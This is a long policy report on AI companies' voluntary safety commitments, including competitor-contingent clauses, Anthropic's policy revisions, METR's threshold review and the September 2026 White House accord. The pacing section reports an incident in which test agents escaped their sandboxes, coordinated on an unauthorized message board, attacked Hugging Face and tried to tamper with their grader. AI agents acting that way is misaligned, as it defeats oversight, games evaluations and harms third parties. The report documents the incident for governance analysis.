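xAI met the deadline only if a draft counts. It published a draft as the Paris summit opened, but the draft applied only to future models not yet in development. The company said it would finish the framework within three months but didn't finish until August 2025. In the meantime, it released its flagship model, Grok 4, without a safety report.

The dispute over Google concerns its reporting rather than its framework. In March 2025 the company made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available, in a release it described as experimental, without a report on its safety tests. It published a short document about three weeks later and a more detailed one after that. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security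 Institute, had examined the model.

Both sides could find support in the texts. The Seoul commitments require companies to assess risks before deploying a model and to be open about how they do it, but set no date for publishing the results. The White House text promises a report for every significant public release within its scope, but also sets no date. If either document had required the report on the day of release, there would have been much less disagreement.

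### Where fulfillment stood in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published its latest scorecard in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence gathered up to June 3. The table combines their grades with each company's record on the Seoul promise. Z.ai is the current name of Zhipu.

| Company | Made the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
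|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

Five of the seven signatories had published a framework, while neither of the non-signatories had. The other two signatories, Z.ai and Mistral, were by then more than a year late. The difference is consistent with signing having had an effect, but the sample is tiny and two of the five had frameworks long before Seoul. Anthropic told the institute that it had implemented most of the measures in its framework, while the index lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs.

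The grades are a poor measure of promise-keeping. They cover subjects on which the companies had promised little or nothing, such as military work, and each expert decides how to weigh the evidence. The institute organized a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed it. Of the eight companies in the previous edition, four received lower overall grades in this one and only Meta received a higher one, but the institute had also added two indicators and a reviewer.

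The index's specific findings are more useful. The reviewers found that companies' frameworks rarely set quantitative thresholds, which makes it hard to assess whether a model has crossed one, although the Seoul text says this should be possible. They found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a threshold to a release decision. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute also said it could not assess how well companies protected their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Protecting weights was the White House promise with the lowest score in 2024, and three years after the promises were made, it was still nearly impossible for outsiders to check.

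Other scorecards grade the frameworks' content. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated them on 65 criteria in July 2025. A score of 0 percent meant that a framework didn't mention the principle, and 100 percent meant exemplary implementation, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored highest with 35 percent. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies 65 criteria to 12 companies, with standards adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Such ratings mostly measure how much a company commits to, so a company could publish a weak framework on time, follow it exactly and still score badly.

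Some frameworks became more detailed in 2026, when legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, so the added detail may be due more to the law than to the Seoul promise. But the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making the decision depend on what rivals do.

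In the Seoul text, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds, with no exception for what rivals do. The text allows approaches to change, so a company that publicly explains why it rewrote its framework may still be following the agreed procedure. But a framework that lets the company go ahead with such a model because a competitor has done so is hard to reconcile with the promise.

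## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise whose content depends on what rival developers do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the 13 safety frameworks that existed in October 2025. In their frameworks, at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) compared the risk from their own models with that from competitors' models, openly or by implication.

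A condition of this kind can oblige a developer to be more careful when its rivals are, as a trustworthy player in an assurance problem would be. But most of the clauses that Williams and colleagues collected allow a developer to be less careful when a rival is.

### Marginal risk

Most of these clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. Suppose people using today's AI models have a 5 percent chance of causing a major cyberattack this year, and a new model would raise the chance to 5.5 percent. The absolute risk would be 5.5 percent, but the new model's marginal risk would be half a percentage point.

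Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because it is easier to estimate than absolute risk. To measure it, a company can compare its model with unaided people, with models from an earlier year or with its own previous model. Comparing it with a competitor's current model is more unusual, because one company's carelessness then makes every other company's models look safer. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths. They found similar reasoning in research on viruses, where one more laboratory adds little risk if many already hold the same virus, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

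### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy made a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", for instance if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help prevent it. Anthropic might then loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

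In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to apply if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards because its models would add only a little risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This clause was still in force in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

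Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do, from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It cites a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for.

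Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too when it announced version 3. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards that later models might need were beyond any single company. The research organization RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

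The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic sets itself public safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and grades its own progress. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must explain in the report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If that argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

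### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

Version 3 also introduced commitments about competitors, in Appendix A. The next table lists them as of version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026.

| Scenario | What triggers it | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
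| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

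Anthropic promises delays only for highly capable models, meaning those it concludes cross its threshold for automating AI research.

Anthropic's new policy promises no delay in the situation that motivated it, in which one competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards. This is true even if all the other competitors are careful, because the second scenario requires strong evidence about every competitor. Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic cannot tell how close its competitors are or how well they protect their models.

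Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and an April 2026 revision clarified that it remained free to do so. Even if Anthropic is sincere, a rival cannot count on it to pause when it has only said it would consider pausing.

Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead is stronger than it may seem, because a developer with a large lead can delay without being overtaken soon. Anthropic has therefore promised caution when it has the least to lose by it and is most likely to keep its word. But a careless competitor can end the commitment just by catching up.

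### What other companies' frameworks allow

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, did not mention competitors' safeguards. The second, in April 2025, covers the case in which another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own safeguards for that type of capability on four conditions:

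- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's
- it shares information to support that claim

Google DeepMind has changed its wording more than once. In February 2025 it said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but kept the option to lower security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. It also said its security recommendations would work only if the whole field applied them.

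The thresholds in Meta's February 2025 framework depend partly on what other developers' models can do. A model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If a rival's model could enable the same attack, Meta's model might never reach that level, so Meta would not have to announce that it was lowering safeguards.

In its framework from the same month, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including models with published weights. Under its own framework, Amazon considers whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools". The only example it gives of such a tool is internet search, so it is unclear whether competitors' models count. If they do, every capable model that anyone released would raise the amount of dangerous help that Amazon could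 treat as normal.

### One careless developer among three

Suppose developers A, B and C have equally capable models. Their safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, where 10 is enough to contain catastrophic risk and 4 is the level each developer would adopt whatever the others did. A and B can follow either of two rules, and they use all the freedom the rule allows.

Under the first rule, A and B start at 10 but may lower their safeguards to match the least careful rival. This resembles Anthropic's 2024 clause. Under the second rule, they start at 4 and must rise to 10 only if they have strong evidence that all their rivals are at 10. This resembles the second scenario in Anthropic's current policy. The table shows the lowest level that each rule allows A and B.

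| What A and B know | Start high, may lower | Start low, must rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing reliable about their rivals' safeguards | 10 | 4 |
| All rivals are at 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C has dropped to 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C has returned to 10, but A and B are still at 4 | 4 | 4 |

After C's defection, both rules allow all three developers to end up at 4. They can stay there even if C changes its mind, because A and B can each point to the other's weak safeguards. A brief lapse by one company could therefore have a lasting effect unless the others agreed to strengthen their safeguards together.

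The rules differ most when developers know little about one another, as is usual. A developer that starts high needs evidence that a rival is careless before it can do less, while one that starts low needs evidence that its rivals are careful before it has to do more. If all three start at 4, each may wait indefinitely for the others to do more, even if all would prefer 10.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer would help prevent two developers from citing each other to keep their protections low. Suppose A, B and C all start at a protection level of 10, and A and B must each stay at least one point above any rival they cite to justify lowering their protections. If C drops to 4, A and B can go no lower than 5. When C returns to 10, neither A nor B can justify staying at 5 by citing the other, which is also at 5, so both have to return to 10.

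The threat of matching could also deter C from defecting, as in the repeated game, because C would gain less of an advantage. But if the threat fails, the public faces three poorly protected models instead of one. The example is harsher than Anthropic's current policy in one respect, because the safeguards that Anthropic plans to keep whatever its competitors do include strong protections against help with biological weapons.

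### Judging a rival's model

Before a company lowers its safeguards because of a rival, it has to judge that the rival's model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that each of these judgements is easy to get wrong.

Companies have trouble measuring even their own models' capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not yet tell whether the model needed them. To judge a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods.

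The rival's safeguards are also hard to assess. A developer may keep some of them secret, and outsiders who test the finished model may be unable to detect measures taken before its release. Two developers may use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards.

Whether the total risk stays the same depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, it would stay the same only if people with bad intentions knew about the less protected model, could easily switch to it and would gain nothing from combining it with another. The last condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. The number of accidents depends on how many people use a poorly protected model, so a second model that gives dangerous health advice harms additional users. The risk of losing control can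 also add up. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2 percent.

These errors are unlikely to cancel out. A company under competitive pressure has a reason to lean toward concluding that its rival is both dangerous and careless, because that conclusion saves it time and money.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could erode. One company's defection could lead many others to lower their safeguards at about the same time. Standards could also slip gradually through decisions that each seem harmless. Ten successive decisions that each raised the total risk by 5 percent would together raise it by 63 percent.

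Standards could slip even if nobody defected. Suppose developers A and B both start with safeguards at 10 and may lower them to match each other, but each thinks the other's safeguards are one point weaker than they are. A sees B at 9 and drops to 9. B then sees A at 8 and drops to 8. After six such steps, one of them is at 4. If each had to stay one point above the level it saw the other at, an error of one point would not lower standards, but an error of two would start the same decline.

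Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from using these clauses. A company that recognized a risk, protected against it and then weakened that protection would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five owners liable.

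### A realistic policy or a broken promise?

The companies have a reasonable argument. If a dangerous model with weak safeguards is already available, stricter safeguards on another model may be a heavy burden and protect few people. Williams and colleagues agree that this is intuitive, but they want much more scrutiny before anyone treats it as good practice. A developer that makes an unconditional promise must also accept the worst outcome in the social dilemma, in which it delays and its rival releases. If the developer would abandon that promise under pressure, a weaker promise that it can keep may be better.

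Anthropic also argues that its earlier policy led it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. GovAI credits such frameworks with laying a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic kept the parts of the policy that it thought had worked, such as setting demanding goals in public.

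Critics consider version 3 a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argued that people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions, and that abandoning them would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. If Anthropic could not make such a commitment, thezvi asked, why should anyone else? But thezvi credited the company for announcing the change before it had broken the old rules. In a second post on the policy, thezvi called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

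The dispute continued into the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3 among several reasons to doubt the company's commitment to safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly steps the company had taken anyway, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests aggressively. These steps are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices without a promise, but they don't give competitors the advance notice that a promise is meant to provide.

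Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed, or was about to cross, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anyone who read the policy closely knew this, which weakens the charge of betrayal a little. But Anthropic replaced the commitment before the exception applied. By its own account in version 3, the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's current promises has to consider that the company could do the same again.

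### The threshold announcement of November 2026

The first real test of the new policy concerned the threshold for automating AI research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever did over an extended period without it. For the second, automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

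Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year by Anthropic's measure, they would have to improve about 81-fold for the pace to double. The company has found the threshold hard to define and revised it in April and July 2026. In July it specified that a steady or slowing pace of progress does not count, even if the pace would have been far slower without AI.

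In its August 2026 risk report, which covered its models as of July 15, Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident about this than before. METR then reviewed the evidence with access to the unredacted report and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

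According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR also thought that the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic had written that the pace increased "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

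The same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving in October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's best estimate was about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that pace. METR attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

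On November 10, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had said in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

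This difference matters for the promises about competitors. Anthropic promised delays for highly capable models, which it defines as models that cross the threshold. But it cited a trend as its reason for saying it had met the threshold, and did not identify any model that had crossed it. The commitment for when Anthropic is in the lead also covers models that it "will imminently develop", so the models it expects could count, but the filing did not specify which models these were or when they would arrive.

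Even if one of them counted, Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR found Anthropic had three unreleased models that were better than any available to the public. That suggests a lead over competitors' released models, but competitors may have unreleased models too. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI has said it is making strong progress toward a model that can do AI research by March 2028. This could count against Anthropic having a lead, depending on how one reads "soon".

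The second scenario is no easier to trigger. It requires strong evidence that every competitor close to such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, but outsiders know little about most developers' safeguards. The announcement therefore did not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything. If a model dramatically accelerated AI development, version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards before continuing, unless the clause about careless rivals excused it.

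Meeting the threshold does matter for Anthropic's own plans, because by then it intended to have carried out ambitious security research, begun logging all its critical AI development and using AI to check the logs, and improved its testing for misaligned behavior and for ways around its safeguards. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, judged from the August report that the company was not close to finishing this work. Anthropic must also obtain a full outside review if a future risk report covers a highly capable model and has important parts redacted.

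In the days after METR's reports, Anthropic promised more information rather than a pause. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy, along with new safety and security measures, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In the November 10 filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. By November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's website. Meanwhile, Anthropic was seeking the industry-wide slowdown that Amodei had proposed in September.

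METR's reviews put some pressure on Anthropic, but the company controlled much of what the public could see. METR takes no payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of an earlier review, which covered the August report's section on misaligned AI, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions.

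McCandlish defended the redactions partly on safety grounds, arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster. This is a real spillover, but withholding the details conflicts with competitor-contingent commitments, which require developers to know how capable and well protected their rivals' models are. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and still could not say with confidence whether the company had crossed its threshold in July. A competitor would have far less evidence for deciding whether Anthropic's models gave it a reason to change its own safeguards.

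## The attempt of 2026 to slow AI development together, and the White House accord

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their isolated environments while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 95 percent of them ran on an unreleased research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the system that graded them. METR investigated and concluded that the agents were probably trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. The damage was small, but OpenAI had lost control of a large group of agents that were working together.

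### Amodei's plan

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved like the ones in July might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers, but that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk.

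He did not propose to stop training models. His plan had three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies:** developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
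- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Amodei considered this the key to verifying any later agreement.

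The agreement among democracies, as Holland & Knight describe it, would include limits on computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Developers could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer went further.

Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Harder ones would require tests before release or set a speed limit for AI that improves itself, and the hardest would slow or pause development as a whole. Without China's participation, he wrote, democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies were ahead.

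### What the other executives promised

The heads of three rival laboratories endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They committed to very different things. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

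Musk and Hassabis made no promises about their own companies in these statements. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Musk wanted rivals to review one another's models before release, and that Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test them. Altman said progress should be slower than it could be, but no executive said how much slower. Anthropic and OpenAI made the only new commitments that day, which were about letting outsiders see what a developer does.

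Admitting evaluators still reveals more about a developer's intentions than an endorsement does, because a developer that intends to race would praise the idea but would not want outsiders watching. How much it reveals depends on what the outsiders can see. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi judged in December that the companies had let evaluators in but had not given them the full access the companies had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

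Anthropic had also said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, which is how a player in an assurance problem would behave. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's newsletter, called this offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

The threat of regulation may explain why the executives agreed so quickly. Members of Congress were pushing to act on AI before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal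 was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favored them.

### Resistance in Washington and Beijing

Within three days, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. He also said that whoever wins AI wins, and a government that believes this has little reason to agree to slow AI development.

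The Chinese response was also hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. This description had some basis in the plan, since Amodei also wanted to widen the American lead through chip export controls.

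The New Indian Express compares this with a two-player race model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the other player sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the second player comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, not when it has fewer chips. By this reasoning, giving Beijing data about incidents like the one in July would do more for a joint slowdown than export controls would, though Amodei spends only one sentence of his essay on the idea.

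Verification is a further obstacle. Amodei compared a speed limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data center training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. The test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Evaluators inside a company could tell what its computers were doing, but China and the United States seem unlikely to admit each other's evaluators any time soon.

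### What competition law allows

American competition law may prevent even willing developers from agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, without considering the reasons for them, such as agreements among competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause has this form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

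The next table combines Felstead's assessments with those of Holland & Knight.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer admits outside evaluators | Low, because it need not coordinate with rivals |
| Developers do safety research together but set their own timetables | Moderate to low, with partial protection under an existing law on joint research |
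| Each developer contracts separately with a shared auditor whose findings can trigger pauses | Higher, because one company's failed test would hold back the others |
| Developers formally agree to pause or slow down | Highest, because a court might refuse to consider the safety benefits |

A promise to stop, a duty to notify the others, verification and a penalty for cheating would all help a pause hold, but they also create legal risk because they help prove that the companies have an agreement. Developers can reduce that risk by making their commitments vague and separate, but then each has less assurance that the others will keep theirs.

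Safety may not be a defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI more leniently, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

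On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. By Felstead's reasoning, the companies have a good defense if each executive was only stating an opinion and each company still decides for itself. Even so, the suit gives executives a reason to be careful about what they say to one another.

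Amodei wanted the US government to grant a narrow waiver for safety talks. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them. Altman replied on September 13 that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin its safety work. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposed any waiver. He argued that a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology under the protection of a waiver.

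Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption because the AI industry is already concentrated, but he supports a narrow mechanism with conditions that would stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue guidance on which safety agreements they would assess for benefits and harms rather than treat as automatically illegal. In *AI & Antitrust*, a survey the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the competition experts who responded also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

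An American waiver would not protect developers in Europe, where, as Constantin notes, the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Developers can already do a good deal of joint work on tests and safeguards at modest legal risk. They need a waiver most for limits on the speed of development, where customers could also lose most if the companies used safety as an excuse.

### The accord of September 29

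Seventeen days after the essay, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI and the company's president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI. The others were Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control:

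- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and that keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and makes sure the company acts on them

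The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories, although both made the 2023 White House commitments and have published safety frameworks. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had publicly backed independent auditors and mechanisms "to make this more than just talk", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. No Chinese or European developer signed.

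The accord is "morally binding", in Trump's phrase, so only the executives' word backs it. According to the text in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the signatories accepted that the measures might later make sense as law, and wrote that their companies were "committed to doing this" whether or not the law required it.

The accord includes none of the limits that Amodei had suggested on computing power, training runs and the use of AI to build AI. It does not address the speed of development, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race.

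The auditor's job is also narrow. It assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", but the company chooses the controls, so a developer with weak controls that work as designed could pass. Certification under the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had the same weakness. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. Anthropic's embedded evaluators may publish what they find, but the four layers require reports only to a board committee.

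The accord added little to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised. It may require more change at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute had found no procedure linking dangerous capabilities to release decisions.

### The dates set in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, representatives of the six companies met the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed on the dates below. The dates come from a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

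| Date | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | To form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | To hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | To announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | To aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance |

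These dates make the accord easier to check. In January, anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor and a copy of its roadmap. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published terms also don't define who counts as independent or how strict the minimum standards must be. The board meeting is only a goal, since the White House said the companies "will aim to" hold it (CNA, 2026). A company could meet every deadline without changing how it tests a model or when it releases one.

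Anthropic may already have an auditor. It hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. The contract could pay for a lot of expertise, but it also gives Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic.

### Steps that companies took alone

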